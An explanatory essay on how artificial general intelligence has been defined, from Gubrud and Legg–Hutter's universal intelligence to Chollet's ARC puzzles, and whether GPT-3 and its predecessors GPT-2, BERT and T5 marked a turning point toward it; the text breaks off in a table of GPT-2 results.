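# What artificial general intelligence means, and whether GPT-3 was a turning point toward it

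## What "general" means, and four senses of "turning point"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be, how good the performance must be, and whether to judge a system by its performance at all or by its ability to learn. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, described it in May 2020. Many people have called it a turning point on the way to AGI, mostly because a single model, without further training, could attempt translation, arithmetic, question answering and many other tasks when given a few examples before the question.

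People still disagree about what AGI means, several generations of models after GPT-3. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that AGI might be imminent or already here. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), replied that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, but that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others.

### Breadth, level and learning

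Narrow AI is the opposite of general AI. Engineers build or train a narrow system for one task or family of tasks. The usual example is a chess program such as Stockfish, which plays better than any human but cannot write a sentence. An early large language model, by contrast, would attempt a poem, a sum or a question about contract law, but do most of them badly. Musser draws the same contrast between pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general though "barely articulate".

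*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) and level (how well it does each). It measures level against people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults fluent in English. It defines breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level, so breadth depends on where one sets the target. An early language model is very broad if its answers only have to be relevant, but it covers few tasks if they have to be reliably correct. Morris and colleagues use this point against people who hold that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. They argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not dependably, does not yet perform well enough to count as AGI, despite its generality.

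Other papers define the axes differently. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) measures level by how difficult a task the system can manage on average, rather than by human percentiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several degrees of generality, one of which is success across domains that need different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general. That objection seems fair for early language models, which did many things but only with text.

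Learning is a third property, separate from breadth and level. When a person plays chess very well, we infer that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines, because engineers can raise a program's score as high as they like by writing knowledge into it or giving it unlimited training data. Two systems could therefore match in breadth and level, with identical scores on the same hundred tasks, even if one had long training on each task and the other could learn a new task from a page of instructions.

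Definitions of AGI treat learning differently. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Morris and colleagues make learning a condition of generality because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists learning as one of ten faculties, alongside memory, reasoning and others. The choice of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim; one based on acquiring skills did not. A single researcher did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, but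 the definitions measure different quantities whatever the scores, so people who use different definitions may still disagree after seeing more evidence about a system.

Some definitions also include autonomy, the capacity to act without a person directing each step. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems". Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their two axes, because people could build an AGI and still choose to use it only as a tool.

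Consciousness is a separate question. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superhuman intelligence or something like having a soul. But even if a system could do every intellectual task that a person can, it would remain an open question whether it experiences anything. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition for this reason, and add that scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, acknowledges that there is no agreed test for AGI either.

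### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the set-up: developers fix the list of all tokens, the vocabulary, before they train the model, and a program called a tokenizer translates between text and tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next:

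$$p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the neural network. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. To produce a text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A language model writes everything this way, including sonnets and computer programs.

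The parameters get their values in training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developers run the model over a huge body of text and compare its predictions with the tokens that follow. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For a single token, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training lowers the average by adjusting the parameters in a very large number of small steps. According to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), how far the average falls depends "in an almost law-like manner" on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power. A formula for this dependence is called a scaling law.

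Predicting the next token is a single task, like playing chess, so it is not obvious why training a model to do it should produce anything general. The usual answer is that text is about everything. To continue "the capital of Peru is" correctly, a model needs some geography, and to continue a worked sum it needs some arithmetic. The essay *Building AGI Using Language Models*, which grants that GPT-3 is not AGI, argues that the crucial difference from chess and Go is that language encodes information about the entire world, while a game's rules do not. This explains where breadth might come from, but it does not guarantee any level of ability or settle the question of learning.

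A pretrained model only continues text. One way to get it to do a particular task is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Each new task needs a new set.

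The alternative is to leave the parameters alone and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model is to continue. A user might type three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence. The most likely continuation is the fourth translation. Brown and colleagues use the term in-context learning when a model does a task better because of instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. They call a test zero-shot if the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, one-shot if it contains one example, and few-shot if it contains several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The prompt and answer together had to fit into 2,048 tokens.

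The word "learning" in these terms suggests more than Brown and colleagues meant to claim. They chose the terms to cover both a model that works out a new task from the examples and one that only recognises a task it met many times in pretraining. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that AGI is about learning.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers. Benchmarks are easy to run and the same for everyone. But if a model has trained on a large part of the web, its training data may have included the test problems or text close to them, a problem called contamination. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend private test sets, since a good score on problems whose solutions a system has already seen is poor evidence of general intelligence.

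### Four claims about GPT-3

People who call GPT-3 a turning point may be making a claim about method, capability, evidence or influence. It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others, and a fair amount of the disagreement seems to come from treating them as the same claim.

The claim about method is that GPT-3 changed how people get a model to do a new task. Researchers had fine-tuned a model for each task, but now they could describe the task to one fixed model in ordinary text. This claim is stronger if fine-tuning was the norm before GPT-3 and prompting became normal practice after it. Brown and colleagues call fine-tuning the most common approach of the preceding years, and they did not use it for GPT-3. Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broad shift from specialised systems to general pretrained models, but it credits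 pretraining in general and names the earlier model BERT alongside the GPT series. It also describes developers as still fine-tuning their models as well as prompting them. Brown and colleagues write that their method resembles the one used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which had already attempted tasks from the prompt, with results far below those of fine-tuned models. Whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 deserves the credit depends on whether a turning point is the first attempt or the first attempt that works well enough for others to adopt.

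The capability claim is that GPT-3 could do kinds of things that earlier models could not do at all. This needs its own evidence, because a new way of giving tasks to a model may not make it any better at them. The best support would be an emergent ability, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, preferably on problems that cannot have been in the training data. Brown and colleagues included some tasks with this in mind, such as unscrambling the letters of words, or using a new word in a sentence after a single definition. Evidence that test problems had appeared in the training data would count against the claim. So would steady improvement from small models to large ones, because GPT-3 would then be continuing an existing trend. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues report fairly smooth gains with size, across models from 125 million parameters upward, though the benefit from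 examples in the prompt often grew with size as well. Smooth gains may not settle the question, because gradual improvement can make a model useful for something it wasn't useful for before, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a new kind of ability or more of an old one.

The claim about evidence, that GPT-3 showed that size alone yields generality, matters most for predictions of AGI. If that is right, researchers could expect still larger models to be more general, without any new idea. A clean test would vary only the model's size and measure how many kinds of task it can do. GPT-3 came fairly close to this, since Brown and colleagues describe their approach as a relatively straightforward scaling up of GPT-2's. But along with the number of parameters, they increased the size and diversity of the data and the length of training. A comparison with GPT-2 therefore cannot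 isolate the effect of the number of parameters, and the smaller models that they trained for comparison with GPT-3 are better evidence.

"Generality" is the other doubtful word in this claim. IEEE's overview reports a recurring argument that current systems owe their breadth to enormous training corpora and lack the kind of reasoning needed to handle truly novel problems. If so, size provides breadth and perhaps a higher level of performance, but learning has to come from something else. Later evidence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes earlier gains largely to larger models and to more data and computing power in the initial training, which supports the case for scale. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from training after that stage and from extra computation while the model is in use, which makes the word "alone" harder to defend.

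Influence differs from the other three senses because GPT-3 could have changed what researchers and funders did even if they had misunderstood it. Evidence of influence would include laboratories and investors changing their plans and giving GPT-3 as the reason. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the move to larger models was well under way. Brown and colleagues report that language models of this type had grown 170-fold, from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, before GPT-3, which was roughly ten times larger again. Somebody else might have built a model of that size soon afterwards anyway.

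Public attention is easier to document. MIT Technology Review (2021) wrote that GPT-3 had caught the public's imagination like no AI since AlphaGo and Deep Blue, and that to many people it looked like a milestone towards true machine intelligence. Those earlier systems played only Go and chess, respectively, so public excitement is no guide to generality. It is also weak evidence about funding. Budgets, hiring and research plans from 2020 and 2021 would be more direct evidence, particularly where the people responsible explained why they changed course.

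## Definitions of AGI before large language models, 1997–2019

By the time OpenAI described GPT-3, people had been defining AGI for more than twenty years. Some defined it by whether a machine could take over human work, and others by how well it could learn something new. These definitions predate GPT-3, so nobody could have shaped them to include or exclude it.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned that self-copying factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He was then at the University of Maryland and wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates to November 1997.

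Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as fast and as complex as the human brain, can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in virtually any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems would not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could do the work. This definition followed from his view that people limit how much a country can produce and how it can fight, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit.

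In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to popularise the term, describes how he came to use it. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

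The inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term because it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed disrespectful to the people who had built systems as good as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used it for a different idea, the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel, the main promoter of the term "AGI", admits that "general" is a problem too, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and he did not use it to mean that a machine could do anything. He thinks that some systems can still be more general than others, and he has proposed a formal measure of generality that is separate from the degree of intelligence.

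### Replacing human workers

In his 2005 *AI Magazine* article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, turned the idea of replacing workers into a test. His employment test measures the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. A machine that can hold a conversation but couldn't do these jobs would score poorly.

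Nilsson argued that researchers should raise the fraction by building general-purpose systems that people could teach, much as they train a new employee, rather than by building a special machine for every job. The fraction alone does not capture this preference, because a thousand narrow programs could produce the same figure as one program that had learned a thousand jobs.

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of work is in the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording matters in practice because the Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise requires someone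 to decide what counts as success, and nearly every word of the definition is open to argument.

The Charter does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. Most adults cannot translate a contract from Finnish into Portuguese, so even a poor translation program outperforms the average adult at this task, though not a professional translator. For most jobs the sensible comparison is with people who do the job for a living, which is close to the choice that Morris and colleagues made explicit in 2023. That still leaves open whether the machine must beat the typical professional or the best one, and whether the professional may use software. "Outperform" is also stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably". Many employers would accept a machine that does a job exactly as well as a person at a tenth of the price, but that machine has not outperformed anyone in quality.

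The Charter does not specify whether "most" refers to workers, wages or kinds of job. In an economy with 70 carers who earn 20 dollars an hour and 30 analysts who earn 80, a system that outperforms all the analysts and none of the carers would cover 30 per cent of the workers, 63 per cent of the wages (2,400 of 3,800 dollars an hour) and exactly half of the kinds of job.

"Economically valuable" work excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, but includes much that is not intellectual, such as plumbing and fruit picking. A system without a body could outperform people at every desk job and still fall short if physical work made up more than half of the total. What counts as valuable also changes, because once machines can do a job cheaply, its market value tends to fall and people move to other work. If the definition covers whatever people earn money for at the time,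 automated jobs drop out of the total and the definition becomes harder to meet. A fixed list of jobs from 2018 would avoid this, but the Charter does not contain one.

One can read "valuable" in the Charter as a sum of money. METR cites a December 2024 TechCrunch report that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition of AGI. Accountants can check a financial target, unlike the Charter's wording, but a company could meet such a target by selling narrow products.

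The Charter does not explain why the systems must be "highly autonomous". The most likely reason is that, without autonomy, it would be unclear whether the system or its user did the work. An engineer with a good simulation program outperforms an engineer without one, but nobody would say that the program does the engineering. A person who has to choose each step and check each result is still doing part of the job. The Charter also does not specify how long a system must work without help to count as highly autonomous, whether an hour or a month.

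The Charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, would satisfy it even though none of them would be general. The definition describes an economic outcome and leaves open how the machines become capable of it.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Being smarter than people is not quite the same as outperforming them at work, because a very clever newcomer may be worse at a job than an ordinary person with ten years' experience. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) treated the two ideas as the same when the Charter was new. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI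 than the Charter did.

Defining AGI by work is attractive because work is what many people care about, and employers have little reason to be impressed by a test score. But evidence is slow to appear, because companies have to build products with a new system, reorganise their offices and deal with licensing rules before it affects employment. If few firms use the system, it may be incapable, or they may not have adopted it yet. Nilsson's test avoids part of this problem because it concerns the jobs that machines could do, whether or not anyone employs them, but somebody still has to try the machine at each job.

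### Universal intelligence: reward across many environments

A few years after Legg suggested the name, he and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They condensed these into a single definition that mentions neither humans nor jobs: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that definition into an equation.

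In Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but it isn't told in advance what earns reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half of the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. The definition therefore covers learning, because the agent has to learn while it plays and collects less reward if it learns slowly.

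A complication is that careful exploration costs reward early and earns it later. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the second agent leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a cut-off, so they admit only environments in which the total reward, over all time, can never exceed 1. An agent's success in one environment is then its expected total reward:

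$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is the environment and $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$. $\mathbf{E}$ is the expected value, an average over all possible outcomes, used because both the agent and the environment may involve chance.

Legg and Hutter then combine the results from different environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They illustrate the principle with the kind of question found in intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone answers 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ = 1 to 4, and then gives 58, but people regard 10 as the intelligent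 answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string has a high $K$, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent, which they write as the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum:

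$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The ordinary $E$ under the summation sign is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward from the first formula.

To illustrate the weighting, suppose there are three environments whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. A generalist earns 0.7 in each.

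$$\Upsilon_{\text{specialist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0) = 0.5$$

$$\Upsilon_{\text{generalist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.7) \approx 0.61$$

The generalist has the higher total score, even though the specialist beats it in the simplest environment. A specialist in the third environment would score only 0.125. Deep Blue roughly resembles that specialist, because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing but play chess. Legg and Hutter conclude that it has less universal intelligence than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards after which observations. They add that if the rules of chess changed, the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas engineers would have to rework Deep Blue.

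The scale has no mark for human level. AIXI is at the top, a theoretical agent that always chooses the best action given everything it has observed, and which no real computer could run. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. They suggest that people may not do so well against some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. This makes the measure awkward to use for recognising AGI, since the term usually implies a comparison with people.

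The standard objection is that nobody can compute $K$. To know that a program is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell in advance which ones. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition, but reply that a definition is not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people check for many. If the definition consisted only of those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all.

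To get a usable test, they propose running the agent in a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a related, computable measure that accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they describe the original measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that estimates can approach the true value without ever settling it. The objection therefore rules out an exact score but not a useful estimate. However, developers can prepare an agent for a finite set of environments if they find out what is in it, a weakness that the original definition avoids.

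Another objection is that the scores depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. The length of an environment's shortest description depends on this machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching machines can add no more than a fixed number of bits to any description, but even one bit can reverse a ranking. In the toy case, suppose that a different machine needs one more bit for each of the two environments where the specialist fails. The weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, and the generalist's score falls to 0.48 while the specialist's stays at 0.5. Legg and Hutter would restrict the choice to simple reference machines, and they expect the differences to be minor for highly intelligent agents. They concede that nobody had found an elegant way to pick the right machine.

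*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. It supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle, there is no particular reason to weight environments by simplicity, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts, just as somebody has to decide how much each task counts in "most economically valuable work".

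Nilsson's test and the universal measure both assess what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers could score very highly, and say they would not mind, because such a machine would really work in all the environments the measure covers. They also leave computing power out of the definition, because a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure rewards an agent for learning quickly once it is in an environment, but does not penalize it for knowledge it already had.

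### Chollet's measure: how efficiently a system learns

Chollet, who worked at Google, made that prior knowledge central to his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. This efficiency depends on the system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalisation. Priors are what the system knows before it meets a task, whether from evolution or from its engineers. Experience is the practice or data it gets. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how different the test is from anything that came before. A given score indicates more intelligence if the system started with less prior knowledge, practised less and faced a less familiar test. Chollet makes these quantities precise using algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that also supplies $K$.

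Suppose two programs each win 80 out of 100 games of a newly invented card game against the same opponents. Program A practised on 10 million games and program B on 50. They are equally skilled, but if neither had any built-in knowledge of card games, B is much more intelligent in Chollet's sense for games of this kind, because it reached that skill with 1/200,000 of the experience.

If B's developers had written a good strategy into it beforehand, it would no longer be impressive that B needed only 50 games of practice, because the developers would have done most of the thinking. If the 100 test games repeat deals that A has already practised, A only has to remember them, and its score is no evidence that it could handle a new deal. A better test would change the rules, say by letting the lowest card win, then give both programs 50 more games and see which of them recovers.

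Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores situations, each with the right action to take. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, if the stored situations covered the game densely enough. More data would make it more skilful but no better at dealing with really different situations. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, it beat top human players, although only in a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

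Chollet ranks systems by how far they generalise. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible position does not generalise, because it never meets a situation it wasn't built to handle. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally, within one known task. A robot that could make a cup of coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, since its makers could not have foreseen every kitchen. The highest level, extreme generalisation, is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that only living things did this, and that deep learning, the family of neural-network methods that includes language models, was still at the local level. He allowed that this might change, but said that a high score at a game would not show it and that someone would have to measure how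 far the system could generalise.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation over the range of tasks that people deal with, which is narrower than the range of environments in the universal measure. He calls it conceptually unsound to aim for AGI in an absolute sense. People can find a short route through a small set of points on a map almost perfectly, but they do badly when asked for the longest route. He compares the mind to the body, which can climb Everest and swim across lakes but is unfit for most of the universe. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can only be good at some problems by being worse at others.

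Legg and Hutter had already answered an argument from this theorem. The argument assumes that every problem has the same weight, whereas their measure gives simple environments more. That seems enough to answer the claim that universal intelligence is impossible, but it does not address Chollet's other point, that people care about some tasks far more than others and that choosing a range of tasks is a value judgement. A range based on human tasks seems more practical for deciding whether a machine is AGI in the ordinary sense, but it hinders comparison between two machines that are nothing like people.

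*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. An old judge who learns slowly may still decide hard cases better than her colleagues, and it would be odd to call her unintelligent. Applying the definition also requires knowing what a system learned before the test and separating relevant experience from irrelevant. This is manageable for a program that practised one card game but much harder for a model trained on a large part of the web.

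### The ARC puzzles

Chollet built a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to put the definition into practice. People now call the original set ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, drawing the output instead of choosing it from a list. *PotARCin* (2026) connects this to the definition by treating the example pairs as the experience and the rule as the skill.

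Here is an invented puzzle of the same type. In the first pair, the input grid has two blue shapes, of three and five squares, and the output grid has only the larger one, in red. In the second pair, the input has blue shapes of two, four and seven squares, and the output has only the largest, again in red. The new grid has four blue shapes. Most people would soon see that they should keep the largest shape and colour it red.

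The puzzle requires no language or facts about the world, but the solver must already be able to see adjoining squares as one object and compare sizes. Chollet based ARC on an explicit set of such priors, which he tried to keep as close as possible to innate human knowledge. A person and a machine can then start with similar knowledge, at least if the machine's developers have not given it more. Each puzzle has only a few example pairs, so every solver also gets the same small amount of experience.

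The test puzzles have to be new to the developers as well as to the system, so that solving them requires generalisation. Chollet supports this requirement with the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like the ones in intelligence tests. Its developer had worked out how to solve the puzzles and written the method into the program, so a good score reflected the developer's ability more than the program's. The same thing can happen with a large collection of different tasks if developers know the tasks in advance, so adding more tasks to a benchmark does not make it a test of learning.

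*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) claims that each puzzle provides too little data for statistical pattern matching to work, so a solver must find the rule. This claim is probably too strong. AI systems had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 by 2026, according to *PotARCin*, which asks whether such scores reflect the robust competence that Chollet wanted to measure. One test is whether a system that has solved a puzzle can apply the same rule to closely related cases.

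An ARC score alone also omits part of Chollet's definition, because it doesn't measure how much experience a system needed to reach that score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. However, the survey compared the cost of reaching a given performance, so its figure doesn't show which systems had learned more beforehand.

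Aguilera Briones objects that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzles may just measure talent for those puzzles. I think this is a fair criticism of ARC but less so of the definition, which could also apply to card games or learning a language. He also notes that the definition leaves open whether doing tasks on request is enough for AGI. A system that learns new skills very efficiently but never decides for itself what to do could do well by Chollet's measure without being "highly autonomous" in the Charter's sense.

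### What to look for in a new system in 2020

Someone using Nilsson's test in 2020 would have checked which jobs on a list the new system could do acceptably. Jobs are bundles of tasks, so a system that could do a fifth of the work in every office might not have been able to do a single whole job, and could have scored close to zero despite being very broad. Someone using the Charter would also have checked whether the system could work without supervision and do better than the people who did the work for a living. A model that writes a paragraph when a person prompts it would have failed on autonomy, however good the paragraph was.

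To estimate a system's universal intelligence, a researcher would have put it in many simple environments and checked whether it earned more reward over time. A language model only continues text, so the test needs some adapting. In the coin game, the researcher could write the earlier tosses and guesses in the prompt and treat the next word as the model's guess. Small successes in a great many games like this would have counted for more than excellent play in one complicated game.

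A researcher following Chollet would have started with the training data. If a model had been trained on thousands of translations, a good translation would have been weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. A task that nobody had ever written down would have been a much better test, especially if the model had only a few examples to learn it from. OpenAI's few-shot prompts for GPT-3 have the same layout as an ARC puzzle, with several worked examples and then a new case. But a task can have this layout without being new, and the researcher would have had to search GPT-3's training text to find out whether it was.

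## GPT-2 and the scaling laws, 2018 to early 2020

OpenAI had already published two results that people often credit to GPT-3. By early 2019, OpenAI's researchers had given a language model tasks in ordinary text, without fine-tuning it. By January 2020, they had a formula that predicted how much better a larger model would perform.

### A separate copy for each task

The first GPT, from 2018, had about 117 million parameters. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers joined the two sentences with a dollar sign and added a small output layer that gave a probability for each of the three answers. They trained the whole network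 on labelled pairs, usually for three passes through the data.

The fine-tuned models beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 datasets. Skipping pretraining lowered the average score on a group of these tasks from 74.7 to 59.9. But the method still needed labelled examples. On a dataset with only 2,490 of them, GPT scored 56 per cent, below the 61.7 per cent scored by an older kind of network.

Google's BERT followed a few months later. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15 per cent of the tokens in a text and trained the model to guess them from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and averaged 82.1 on a set of language tests where GPT had averaged 75.1. Each task again had its own fine-tuned model, trained on between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised machines for any result in the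 paper, and the main expense was getting people to label the examples.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT could only output a label or a passage copied from its input, whereas T5 took in text and produced text for every task. It could translate a sentence, classify a review, or estimate a number by writing out the digits. Developers could use the same model and training procedure across tasks, but they still fine-tuned T5 on examples of each one.

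The result was an odd mixture. Pretraining gave a model something useful for many tasks, but each fine-tuned copy was a narrow system.

### Tasks in plain text: GPT-2

OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Radford, Wu and colleagues called the systems of the time "narrow experts" and wanted to build generalists without labelling a dataset for every task. Other researchers had tried training one model on many labelled tasks at once, but the two most ambitious attempts had used only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and training goal. If a model needs hundreds or thousands of examples to learn one task, it may need as many tasks to learn to be general, which would be too many to assemble by hand.

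Their alternative was to use demonstrations that people had already written. A web page might quote a French proverb and then explain it in English, and a model that predicts the explanation well has, in effect, translated the proverb. They put this in terms of probabilities. A system for one task estimates $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$. A general system has to know which task to do as well, so it must estimate

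$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

Since all three can be text, a language model can in principle estimate this without any new machinery.

The idea of giving tasks in text to a model trained only to predict text came from GPT-2 rather than GPT-3, though it had precursors. Radford and colleagues credit McCann and colleagues, who in 2018 had written tasks as text but trained their model on labelled answers. The first GPT paper also included a few experiments without fine-tuning, an approach that GPT-2 made its main method. To classify a review, for instance, Radford and colleagues added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative".

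GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could read 1,024 tokens at a time. Its training text came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The researchers tested it on tasks for which it had no fine-tuning at all:

| Task | Prompt | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document (CoQA) | Document, conversation so far, then "A:" | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
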